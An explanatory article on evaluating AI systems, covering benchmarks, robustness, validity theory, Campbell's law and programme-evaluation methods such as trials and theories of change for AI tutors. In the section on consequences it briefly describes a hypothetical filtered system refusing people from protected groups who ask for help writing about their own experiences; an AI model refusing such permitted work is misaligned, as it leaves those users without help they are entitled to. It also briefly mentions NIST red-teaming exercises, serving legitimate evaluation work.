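# Combining technical robustness and social considerations in AI evaluation

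## What do technical tests of an AI system show, and what do they leave out?

AI evaluation measures how an AI system behaves and how it affects people, so that someone can make a decision about it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition in its survey of more than 125 papers. The decision-maker may be a developer considering whether to release a product, a hospital or bank considering whether to buy it, or a regulator. Much of the field is technical, with evaluators giving the system tasks and scoring its outputs. Other work draws on psychology, economics and the study of public policy to examine the people who use a system and others affected by its results. The two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions, since a system may answer test questions well and still fail the person relying on it. Combining them means planning an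 evaluation so that both inform the same decision.

A *model* is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces an answer. A *system* is a model plus what a company adds to it, such as standing instructions, search tools, filters and a user interface. A *deployment* is a system in use at a particular place, by people with their own training, workload and rules. A hospital and a law firm can buy the same system and end up with different deployments. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as focused on models, although companies and officials use the resulting scores to decide on releases, purchases and policy.

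### Three ways of testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same questions under the same conditions, so evaluators can attribute differences in results to the models. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks for generative AI consist of separate questions with one reply each. Evaluators often have another language model mark the answers because there are too many for people to read. The scores usually go on a public leaderboard.

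In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, included it in a pilot evaluation of chatbots. Red teamers had to get a travel planner to confidently state false information, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. They also tried to extract plot spoilers, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information, from a television guide. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

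Field testing means observing ordinary people using a system in realistic conditions. NIST gave its field testers everyday tasks, such as planning a meal around their own dietary restrictions, and let them chat with the system until they felt they had what they needed. The testers then rated the answers for accuracy and completeness and estimated how likely they were to cook the meal. This is much closer to real use than a benchmark, but the tasks were still assigned, and the estimates don't show whether anyone cooked the meal.

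### Technical robustness

Technical robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when inputs, conditions or attackers vary. Before testing it, evaluators must specify what should stay steady and under which changes, which *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. For a filter that picks videos for children, the measure to keep steady is the share of approved videos that are harmless, even if the filter wrongly blocks some good ones. For a shoplifting detector, it may be the share of thieves caught, even if the detector raises some false alarms. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, Article 15 sets no metric or threshold.

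As for what a system must withstand, four forms come up again and again:

- **Changed wording.** The evaluator rephrases a question, or renames the people in it, and checks whether the answer still holds.
- **Unfamiliar data.** Conditions drift away from those in the training data. A medical system may meet a different model of CT scanner or a lower radiation dose.
- **Attack.** Someone builds an input in order to mislead the system, often by changing very little.
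- **Repeated trials.** Generative models produce their output partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later.

An AI system that is robust in one way may not be robust in another, and not every kind of robustness matters in every setting. For example, an epidemiologist's forecasting model may not need the protection against attack that a self-driving car needs.

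*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published by Google researchers in November, tests models with both changed wording and repeated trials. It measures how often leading models get easy questions wrong, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants in which the researchers renamed things, reordered clauses or altered the picture while keeping the logic. They put every question to 18 models six times, without search or other tools, so the results apply to the models and not to the systems built on them.

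On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right in a family of four questions, with four tries at each question. The same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The drop follows from how the score is calculated. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to pick four things from *n*. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy across the family is 23 out of 24, or 96%, but its chance of four correct tries on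 the fourth question is 5/15, so its family score is 33%. Small differences between models widen in the same way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

Which number matters depends on the use. Single-try accuracy matters to someone who asks one question and can check the reply, while the score for getting all sixteen answers right matters more to a company that runs the same step thousands of times with nobody watching. Neither figure gives an everyday error rate, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. The 86% also has no human score to compare it with, because nobody asked a person for sixteen correct answers. Four people each tried the original question in a family once and were right 91% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try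 accuracy.

### Contextual robustness

In the coffee mug experiment, the researchers fixed the right answers in advance, and there was no user with a purpose that the answers could serve. NIST uses the term *contextual robustness* for how well a system maintains its performance across real settings of use and the expectations of the people in them. It adapted the term from an international standard's definition of robustness, which refers to performance "under a variety of circumstances", and counted users' expectations among those circumstances. Its glossary defines context to include the users, their goals and resources, and their physical, social, cultural and organisational surroundings.

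The institute's meal-planning prompts start with a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then request the same meal for a vegetarian, for under $50, for someone with a nut allergy, and for someone with coeliac disease. An evaluator can use fixed prompts like these to catch a recipe that wrongly includes wheat, but has to watch or ask people to find out whether someone with coeliac disease would spot the mistake before eating.

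Technical and contextual robustness are not sharply separated. Tamponi and colleagues argue that even technical robustness depends on how a system is used, because the use determines which changes matter and how much loss of performance is tolerable. With contextual robustness, people's expectations are also part of what is measured, so two groups of users can have good reason to judge identical outputs differently.

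### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

Calling a system sociotechnical means treating a technology and the people and institutions around it as one system whose results depend on both. The idea comes from British coal mines. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a paper on the mechanised "longwall" method of mining coal. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that small groups of miners had once run the whole cycle of work themselves. Longwall mining replaced them with large shifts in which each man did one task and supervisors coordinated the work. Output did not rise in step with mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20%.

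Bamforth had also found an exception, a Yorkshire seam where the miners had gone back to self-managing groups while keeping a higher level of mechanisation. Output there was high and absence was low. The regional coal board feared that more independent groups would weaken its control, so it stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper.

Trist, Higgin and colleagues gave firmer numbers in a later study, *Alternative Work Organizations*, which compared two coal faces at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology and similar geology. On the first, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for a single task. On the second, 41 men rotated through the tasks and split their joint pay equally. The first face reached 78% of its estimated potential output, after an allowance for its poorer haulage, and the second reached 95%. Absence was 20% on the first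 and 8.2% on the second. Men on the first face spent a quarter of their working time on jobs that another group had created, such as clearing coal left by the previous shift. The study covers only one pair of faces, and Trist and colleagues say they can vouch for the direction of the difference but not its size.

Trist's colleague Fred Emery made the theory's best-known claim later, in the 1960s. He argued that optimising only the technical side or only the social side gives a worse overall result than the two could give together. The coal-face comparison is good evidence for the more modest claim that the same machinery can give very different results when work is arranged differently. It did not test whether better machinery makes matters worse when the arrangements stay the same, which is how people often state the principle now.

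Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) apply the stronger version to AI in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*. They suspect that unrealistic test scenarios are one reason systems do worse in operation than in the laboratory. This is still a suspicion, and they say the most compelling cases tend to come up in practitioners' panel discussions and seldom reach the research literature.

### Which method answers which question

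Schwartz and colleagues sort the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term results of its use, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. They match four approaches to these orders. One is benchmarking, and another, testing and evaluation, covers a wider set of trials, including trials with users. Verification and validation checks a system against its specification or its maker's claims. Programme evaluation, borrowed from public policy, is the systematic study of whether a policy, service or project works, for whom, why and at what cost.

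| Approach | Order of effects | Where it takes place | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | First | On a computer | How often does the system give the most accurate answer? How fast does it run? |
| Testing and evaluation | First and second | On a computer, in a laboratory, in the place of use | Do users get value from its summaries? Where should we expect productivity gains? |
| Verification and validation | First and second | On a computer, in a laboratory, in the place of use | Does it sort content as the vendor claims? Does it reliably make videos to users' specifications? |
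| Programme evaluation | Second and third | In a laboratory, in the place of use | Do AI assistants improve the quality of work? How will productivity gains change different kinds of employment? |

The two middle rows cover the same orders and places. They differ mainly in the standard applied, which is users' needs in one and a specification or sales claim in the other. Red teaming and field testing have no rows of their own. Schwartz and colleagues treat them as ways of gathering data, using red teaming to find failures and field testing to learn the extent to which they occur in regular use. The line between second and third order is also less strict than the table suggests, because elsewhere in the same paper they count changes to the workforce as second-order.

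Misinformation, which Weidinger and colleagues break into parts, shows why one method is not enough. An evaluator can check whether a statement is true from the model's output alone, but learning whether people believe it requires a study with people. Understanding how it spreads requires looking at the wider system of websites, feeds and institutions that the output enters.

### What technical tests do well, and where they stop

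Studies of people are slow and hard to repeat exactly, whereas evaluators can run the same benchmark on every new model the day it is released and compare the scores. A benchmark can also locate a fault precisely. In one family of spatial puzzles, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused almost no trouble. A field test would be unlikely to isolate that fault. Testing before release also lets developers fix a fault cheaply and before it has hurt anyone.

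Some technical tests need far more money and computing time than others. An older reading-comprehension benchmark such as SQuAD runs on a laptop within a few hours. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad suite of tests from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones.

Benchmark scores become inflated when test questions leak into training data or developers tune their models to the test. Keeping questions secret helps, and Kelly and colleagues hold back 432 of their 544. A score also depends on which questions the benchmark includes, so a broader set makes the score more informative. Even with these remedies, a score may not support a claim about a system in use. That depends on validity, the degree to which evidence supports how a result is interpreted and used.

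Technical tests also leave out users, which is harder to fix. Schwartz and colleagues say that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking is that it ignores how people interpret outputs and act on them. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written computer code that runs correctly but that users misunderstand and apply in the wrong place. A benchmark that only checks whether the code runs would pass it. The benchmark's makers could add a readability check once someone has seen users make this mistake and reported it.

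## When does a test score support a claim about an AI system in use?

Suppose a language model gets 90% of the questions right on a medical licensing exam. People could cite that score as evidence that the model is good at exam questions, that it knows medicine, or that it can safely advise patients. The score is much stronger evidence for the first claim than for the last. Specialists in educational testing have worked on this problem for about a century, because schools and employers also use test scores to make decisions about people.

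### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity applies to the meaning someone gives to a test score and any action they take because of it, rather than to the test itself. Scores also depend on who takes the test and in what setting, so evidence from one group or place may not apply to another.

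Earlier theorists had split validity into three types. A test had content validity if it covered the subject, criterion validity if its scores correlated with an outcome such as later grades, and construct validity if its scores reflected the construct, the abstract property it was meant to measure. Messick objected that this split let people substitute one type for another. In his unified view, coverage of the subject and correlation with later grades are both evidence in a single judgement about what the score means. He included the consequences of using the test in that judgement, because judging how well a test does its job requires looking at what happens when people use it.

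Messick named two main threats to validity. A test can leave out important parts of the construct, which he called *construct underrepresentation*. Its scores can also depend on things outside the construct, which he called *construct-irrelevant variance*. For example, a history exam with very difficult wording gives weak readers a lower mark than their knowledge of history deserves, and a reading test gives too high a mark to a pupil who already knows the passage.

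Both kinds of distortion affect language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 21.1% require answers in a specific format, which can lower the score of a model that knows the answer. Test questions that leak into training data raise scores, much as a familiar passage does on a reading test.

### From an exam mark to advice for patients

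Messick's framework is broad, and it can be hard to know where to start. Michael Kane, another testing theorist, proposed writing out the reasoning from test answers to decision as an argument, then checking each step. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) gives the fullest account of this approach. The argument typically has four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The claim fails if any of these inferences fails, no matter how good the evidence is for the others.

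**Scoring** is the step from the model's answers to its mark. For multiple-choice questions, this requires a correct answer key and software that reads the model's choice properly. Written advice is harder to mark. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on Kane's approach, includes the selection and training of raters among the evidence for this step. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on language models as raters, distinguishes random errors, which make repeated marks inconsistent, from systematic errors, which push marks in one direction. If the model doing the marking gives long answers higher marks because of their length, averaging ten of its marks for each answer won't remove that bias. The evaluator would have to compare its marks with those of clinicians.

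Scoring also includes how marks are combined. Kane had analysed a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus, and Messick pointed out that its total score let strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Similarly, a model could score 90% on the medical exam but lose most of the other 10% on questions about drug doses.

**Generalisation** is the step from this exam paper to all the questions examiners might reasonably have set from the syllabus. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article on school exams, explains that Kane calls this larger set the "universe of generalisation". If the paper has 200 questions, drawn at random from that universe, the standard error of a 90% score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. The model's accuracy across the whole universe is then probably between 86% and 94%. But this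 calculation assumes that the model hasn't seen the questions. If it has memorised some of them, the evaluator needs its score on a fresh paper.

**Extrapolation**, the step from exam questions to real work, is the weakest part of the claim about patients. An exam question usually sets out the relevant symptoms clearly, but a patient may leave out the most important one, describe it in a second language or misunderstand the reply. Giving safe advice requires drawing out the facts and being understood, so the exam measures only part of the ability to give it. More exam questions would narrow the margin of error but leave these skills untested. Testing them requires evidence from people who use the system, such as experiments in which they ask it for advice.

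A high score on a medical exam is better evidence about a medical student than about a model, because the student has also spent years examining patients under supervision. Schwartz and colleagues warn that testing models on admission and professional exams can distort perceptions of progress, because examiners designed those tests for other purposes. Similarly, a high mark on a school algebra exam is good evidence that a model can solve equations, but a tutor also has to work out why a pupil got one wrong and hold back the answer long enough for the pupil to learn.

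**Decision** is the step from judging how well the system advises patients to judging whether a hospital should use it. The exam's pass mark is little help because examiners chose it for people with clinical training. The hospital needs to know how serious the system's mistakes are, whether some groups of patients get worse advice, and what patients would do without it. A system slightly worse than a nurse might still help people who would otherwise ask nobody, but it might harm people who would otherwise have called the nurse. Without this evidence, an evaluator who shows that the advice is usually good still can't justify recommending the system.

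### How the theory reached AI research

Computer scientists took up these ideas partly through research on fairness. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argued that many of the harms studied there come from a mismatch between a construct and how it is measured. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and makes the measure depend on where the police patrol.

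*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to generative AI. It adapted a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The table applies the framework to the fairness of a medical chatbot.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the term | All the meanings of "fair" |
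| Systematised concept | An explicit definition that links the term to things people can observe | Patients with the same clinical need get equally good advice, whatever their sex |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure for producing measurements | Pairs of patient descriptions that differ only in sex, with instructions for nurses who mark the replies |
| Instance-level measurements | The results for individual outputs | The nurses' mark for each reply |

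The definition in the second row follows Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*. They divide unfairness into three parts: the benefit or harm that people receive (*b*), the factors that can justify a difference between them (*d*), and the factors that cannot (*s*). A system is fair if, for every level of *d* and any two groups *s* and *s′*,

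F(*b* | *s*, *d*) = F(*b* | *s′*, *d*),

where F is the distribution of benefits and harms. In the chatbot example, *d* is clinical need, *s* is the patient's sex and *b* is the quality of the advice.

Someone else could reasonably choose another definition and reach the opposite verdict from the same replies. Imagine that 100 men and 100 women consult the chatbot, and that 40 of the men and 20 of the women need urgent care. The chatbot refers 90% of urgent cases and 10% of the others to a hospital, regardless of sex. By Truong and colleagues' definition, with clinical need as the justifying factor, its referrals are fair. But it refers 42 men and only 26 women, so its referrals are unfair if fairness means equal referral rates. More data wouldn't settle which definition to use. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness metrics look mathematical but are really about values,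 and that people should debate them openly as such.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often seem to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both relied on paid online workers who had only a general definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) point out in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that some benchmarks don't name a real-world concept at all and treat the score as self-explanatory.

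An explicit definition also lets more people take part. Many patients and nurses could object to a written definition of fair advice, though few could find a flaw in a scoring program. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes how this could work for a measure of text that demeans social groups. It defines such text by a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals. Someone from one of the groups might notice that the list leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

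### How well benchmark makers justify their tests

Bean and colleagues' review shows how common these gaps are. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then checked the 522 by hand and kept 445, each with a new or substantially changed benchmark.

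Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, but a paper could meet this standard just by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better.

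Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so most gave readers little help with the generalisation step in Kane's argument. For the extrapolation step, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues also describe a problem with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers.

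The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues find GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, generally valid as a measure of school maths. They are more cautious about treating the same score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.

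### Campbell's law

A test score can become weaker evidence once people have a reason to raise it. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to track. This is now known as Campbell's law. He thought school tests, for example, could be useful indicators under ordinary teaching but would lose that value once high scores became the goal.

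American schools have provided much of the evidence, because many districts attach consequences to test results. Some rate teachers with statistical models that, as Jacobs and Wallach describe, use changes in pupils' scores as a proxy for teachers' effectiveness. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Daniel Koretz and colleagues studied a large district that had switched to a different maths test. Third-graders' average score fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when that test still counted. Much of the recovery therefore seems to have come from pupils getting used to the new test rather than learning more maths.

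Some teachers went further and cheated. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for suspicious patterns in Chicago pupils' test answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year, and found that even fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often they cheated.

Benchmark scores can become inflated in a similar way. When researchers tested models on new questions like those in GSM8K, performance dropped significantly. Like Koretz, they compared results on a familiar test with results on one that nobody had prepared for.

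The causes can differ, though. A teacher who changes a pupil's answers knows this is cheating, whereas Bean and colleagues think test questions are likely to end up in training data even when AI developers act in good faith. Developers also keep the techniques that raise scores on popular benchmarks and drop the others, so over time their methods fit those benchmarks particularly well, even if nobody intends this. The problem is also easier to correct in AI than in schools, because a school can't teach the same children twice, but evaluators can write new questions and run them on the same model.

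Campbell also predicted that the activity being measured would suffer. Schwartz and colleagues say this can happen in AI when developers optimise for leaderboards at the expense of their models' robustness in real use. This is plausible, given how much benchmarks influence research priorities, but it is harder to demonstrate than score inflation because no comparable field of AI research did without leaderboards.

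### Are the consequences of a test part of its validity?

Cizek disagrees with Messick's decision to include consequences in validity. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, he argues that "validity" has come to refer to two incompatible concerns: how well the evidence supports an interpretation of a score, and how well it supports a use. Two people could agree that an exam accurately measures a chatbot's medical knowledge and disagree about whether a hospital should replace its nurse helpline with the chatbot. Their disagreement might be about cost, law or acceptable risk, which are matters of policy. Treating these as part of validity could let people dismiss an accurate test because they dislike what someone did with the results.

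Messick had already answered an earlier form of this objection. In his view, whether a harmful consequence makes the use of a test invalid depends on how the harm came about. Suppose the hospital's chatbot does well on the exam, but too few women with heart attacks reach emergency care after consulting it. If the exam described only symptoms typical in men, the score was misleading and the problem is one of measurement. If the chatbot gives the right advice but the women can't get an ambulance, the problem is with policy rather than the exam. Messick also argued that values were part of testing from the start, since words such as "competence" imply a view of what is good.

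This reply leaves much of Cizek's argument intact, because some harms are still matters of policy. But the hospital could not know which problem it had until someone looked into what happened to the women. Evidence about consequences therefore helps to check what a score means, whatever one calls that evidence.

A harm can result from both how a measure defines a concept and how a developer uses the measure. Wallach and colleagues imagine a developer that uses a measure of demeaning text to suppress such text. The system might then refuse when people from the groups it is supposed to protect ask for help writing about their own experiences. This would happen partly because the definition doesn't distinguish an insult from an account of being insulted, and partly because the developer chose to block everything the measure picked up.

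## How do evaluators of public programmes find out what works, and why?

Programme evaluation offers methods for finding out what happened to the women who consulted the hospital's chatbot. The field grew quickly in the United States in the 1960s, when the federal government was spending heavily on schooling, job training and poverty relief and wanted to know what the money achieved. Its methods suit AI because a hospital or school that adopts an AI system is running a programme. It pays for the system, trains staff to use it and expects patients or pupils to benefit.

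### Merit, worth and timing

The philosopher Michael Scriven, one of the field's founders, defined evaluation as establishing the merit, worth or significance of something. Clinton and Hattie (2024) explain in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* that merit roughly means quality and worth means value. Worth depends on who needs the thing and what alternatives they have. An AI tutor that explains algebra well has merit, but it is worth little to a school whose pupils still struggle with subtraction.

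Scriven (2004), in *Key Evaluation Checklist*, tells evaluators to count a programme's costs and compare it with its "critical competitors", the other ways of getting similar benefits for the same money or less. The comparison should usually include a much cheaper option that works nearly as well and a more expensive one that does far more. To judge the worth of the AI tutor, an evaluator might compare it with a good workbook and with a human tutor twice a week. AI benchmarks mostly compare models with other models, but a school has to choose between the AI tutor and alternatives like these.

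Scriven also thought that a programme's most important effects are often unexpected, so an evaluator who tests only for the official goals will miss them. One remedy is goal-free evaluation, in which the evaluator studies what changed without using those goals as a guide. In a school with an AI tutor, such an evaluator would ask pupils and teachers what had changed since it arrived, and might learn that pupils had stopped asking each other for help.

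The terms *formative* and *summative* are Scriven's too. Formative evaluation aims to improve something while it is being developed, and summative evaluation judges it for someone who has a decision to make. Clinton and Hattie repeat an analogy from another theorist, Robert Stake, in which evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the guests do. The psychologist Lee Cronbach thought evaluation did more good while a course could still change, and that evaluators shouldn't decide whether a programme was worthwhile. Scriven disagreed on both points. Parents want to know if a reading method is half as effective as another at the same price, and Scriven thought it was the evaluator's job to tell them.

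The same test can serve both purposes, but not always at once. If a developer has spent months using a set of maths problems to find and fix the tutor's mistakes, a school deciding whether to buy it needs new problems. Scriven also insisted that formative work be as rigorous as summative work, because a wrong finding partway through development misdirects the developers. The later formative stages on Scriven's list include trials in which typical users work on their own in their usual surroundings, with no developers present.

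### Compared with what?

If maths scores rise in the year a school introduces the tutor, the cause might instead be a new teacher or an easier exam. Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, set out this problem with Julian Stanley in 1963. A study has *internal validity* if it shows that the programme caused the change in the people studied. It has *external validity* if the finding also holds for other people, places and times.

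Internal validity depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. Nobody can observe that, but a randomised trial gives a good estimate of it. The evaluator chooses at random who gets the programme, so the groups with and without it differ only by chance in everything else.

*Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports a trial of this kind in India on Mindspark, a teaching program that tests pupils and then gives them maths and language exercises at their own level. The program draws on a large bank of questions and predates today's chatbots. In a 2016 working paper with the same title, Muralidharan and colleagues describe recruiting 619 pupils from public middle schools in Delhi and giving about half of them, chosen by lottery, free places at after-school centres. After four and a half months, the lottery winners scored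 0.37 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.23 higher in Hindi. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a gain of 0.37 would take a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile.

The researchers compared all the winners with all the losers, even though winners attended only 58% of sessions on average. Leaving out poor attenders would have biased the comparison, because pupils who turn up every day probably differ from the rest in motivation. The result is therefore the effect of *offering* places. The researchers estimated that attending for 90 days would raise maths scores by 0.6 standard deviations. Neither effect can be attributed to the software alone, since each 90-minute session included 45 minutes in a small group with a teaching assistant.

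Random assignment did much less to support external validity, because the pupils had all shown an interest in the centres and the staff had no other job than running Mindspark. This is a common difficulty. In *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, a review of four decades of programme evaluation, Brown (2020) notes that results may not generalise if people have to consent to join a trial.

When evaluators can't assign people to a programme by lottery, they use what Campbell and Stanley called quasi-experiments. Campbell and Laurence Ross later used one to study a crackdown on speeding that Connecticut began at the end of 1955. Road deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown. Campbell and Ross looked at deaths over several years and in neighbouring states, and pointed out that 1955 had been unusually bad, so deaths would probably have fallen in 1956 whatever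 the police did. Similarly, a school that buys an AI tutor after its worst-ever exam results would probably see better results the next year even without the tutor.

Another design compares people just above and below a cut-off. If the school gives the tutor only to pupils who score below 40 on an entry test, those who scored 39 and 41 should be nearly alike in other ways, so an evaluator can compare how they do later. The simplest option for a school with too few licences is still to allocate them by lottery.

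### From correct answers to learning

A trial that finds no effect doesn't show where the programme went wrong. From the 1970s the sociologist Carol Weiss argued that evaluators should spell out the steps by which a programme is supposed to work and check each one. These steps are now often called the programme's theory of change. Weiss distinguished the steps needed to deliver a programme from the changes in people that are supposed to produce the result. Huey Chen, who developed a similar approach with the sociologist Peter Rossi in the 1980s, objected to "black box" evaluations, which measure a programme's outcomes without examining how it produces them.

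For an AI tutor, a simple theory of change has four steps. The tutor gives correct explanations, pupils use it, they practise with it instead of copying its answers, and they learn more as a result. An evaluator would look for evidence on each one. To see why that matters, take some invented numbers. Let *a* be the share of explanations that are correct, *u* the share of pupils who use the tutor regularly, and *p* the share of those users who practise. A pupil who practises with a tutor that is always correct gains *g*, and a pupil who copies loses *c* by skipping the work. If the gain from practice is proportional to the tutor's accuracy, the average effect across all pupils is

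*u* × [*p* × *a* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*].

The table sets *g* at 0.30 standard deviations and *c* at 0.10. These figures are invented too.

| | Old model | New model | New model, more copying | Old model, less copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations (*a*) | 80% | 96% | 96% | 80% |
| Pupils who use it regularly (*u*) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Users who practise (*p*) | 50% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
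| Average effect, in standard deviations | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.055 |

The new model makes a fifth as many mistakes, which would be a large improvement on any benchmark. Yet the average effect grows by only about 0.01 standard deviations, which would move a pupil in the middle of the group up by less than half a percentile. If the more reliable answers also lead a few more pupils to copy, pupils learn less than they did with the old model. Keeping the old model and persuading another fifth of its users to practise raises the average effect by almost three times as much as the technical improvement does.

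Other assumptions would favour the new model. If the old model's mistakes were driving pupils away, and the new one raises regular use from 40% to 60%, the average effect would double to 0.056. The school can't tell from a benchmark which of these cases it is in.

The difference between the first two columns would also be hard to detect in a trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² pupils. Here that means about 170,000 pupils per group, even if the evaluator can assign pupils individually instead of by school. Adjusting for earlier test scores would lower the number, but hardly enough for a single district to run the trial. Measuring the share of pupils who copy is much easier.

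In a process evaluation, evaluators examine whether staff delivered a programme as planned, whom it reached and what people did with it. The evaluator of an AI tutor would check the usage logs, read a sample of conversations for signs of copying, and sit in on lessons to see what pupils do when they get stuck. Brown expects most of the learning about what works to come from detailed data of this kind, linked to estimates of impact. He considers this work much harder to do well than measuring impact.

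### A dispute over logic models in schools

Evaluators often draw a theory of change as a *logic model*, a diagram that runs from inputs through activities and outputs to outcomes. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), by the education nonprofit Bellwether, urges American schools and software companies to use logic models for AI. It complains that most AI tools for schools are measured by easily counted outputs, such as logins or hours saved. For an AI maths tutor, minutes of use are an output and better numerical fluency is an outcome. In one example, a school leader considering an AI lesson planner first surveys teachers about how long planning takes and has department heads rate a sample of lessons, to provide a baseline for later comparison.

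In *NEPC Review*, a critique for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado Boulder, Robinson (2025) agrees that login rates reveal little about learning and that schools are vulnerable to marketing. But Robinson accuses Bellwether of presenting logic models as simple and neutral when evaluators have long documented their faults. The models are linear, cope badly with changing conditions, and tend to omit what evaluators call "dark logic", the ways a programme could do harm. Robinson also objects that Bellwether assumes schools should adopt AI and doesn't explain how it chose the experts it interviewed.

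The complaint about harm is fair, though Bellwether does warn that some tools may raise short-term performance while weakening deeper understanding, and its suggested measures include gaps between groups of pupils. But the lesson-planner example anticipates only benefits, such as better lessons or teachers who stay in the job longer. A school that followed it would have no plan for detecting whether new teachers were failing to learn how to plan a lesson. In the AI tutor calculation, leaving out the loss from copying would raise the old model's effect from 0.028 to 0.048 and hide most of the reason to worry about copying.

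Evaluators can still use logic models, which Robinson says may have value in particular contexts. They can add possible harms to the diagram as branches and measure them like any others. The assumption that schools should adopt AI is harder to fix this way, because a logic model for an AI tutor starts with the tutor already in the school. Considering Scriven's critical competitors prompts evaluators to ask whether a workbook would do, which the logic model does not.

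### The same software in different schools

A theory of change can hold in one place and fail in another. Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley developed realistic evaluation to address this problem in a 1997 book. They thought evaluators should ask what works for whom and in what circumstances, because asking only whether a programme works was too crude. Evaluators express their answers as *context-mechanism-outcome configurations*. One of Pawson and Tilley's examples is closed-circuit television in car parks. A camera can't physically stop a thief, but it might deter thieves who fear being caught, or the signs might remind drivers to lock their cars. Each of these mechanisms needs the right conditions. For example, cameras will do little to help catch thieves if no guards or police are nearby to respond.

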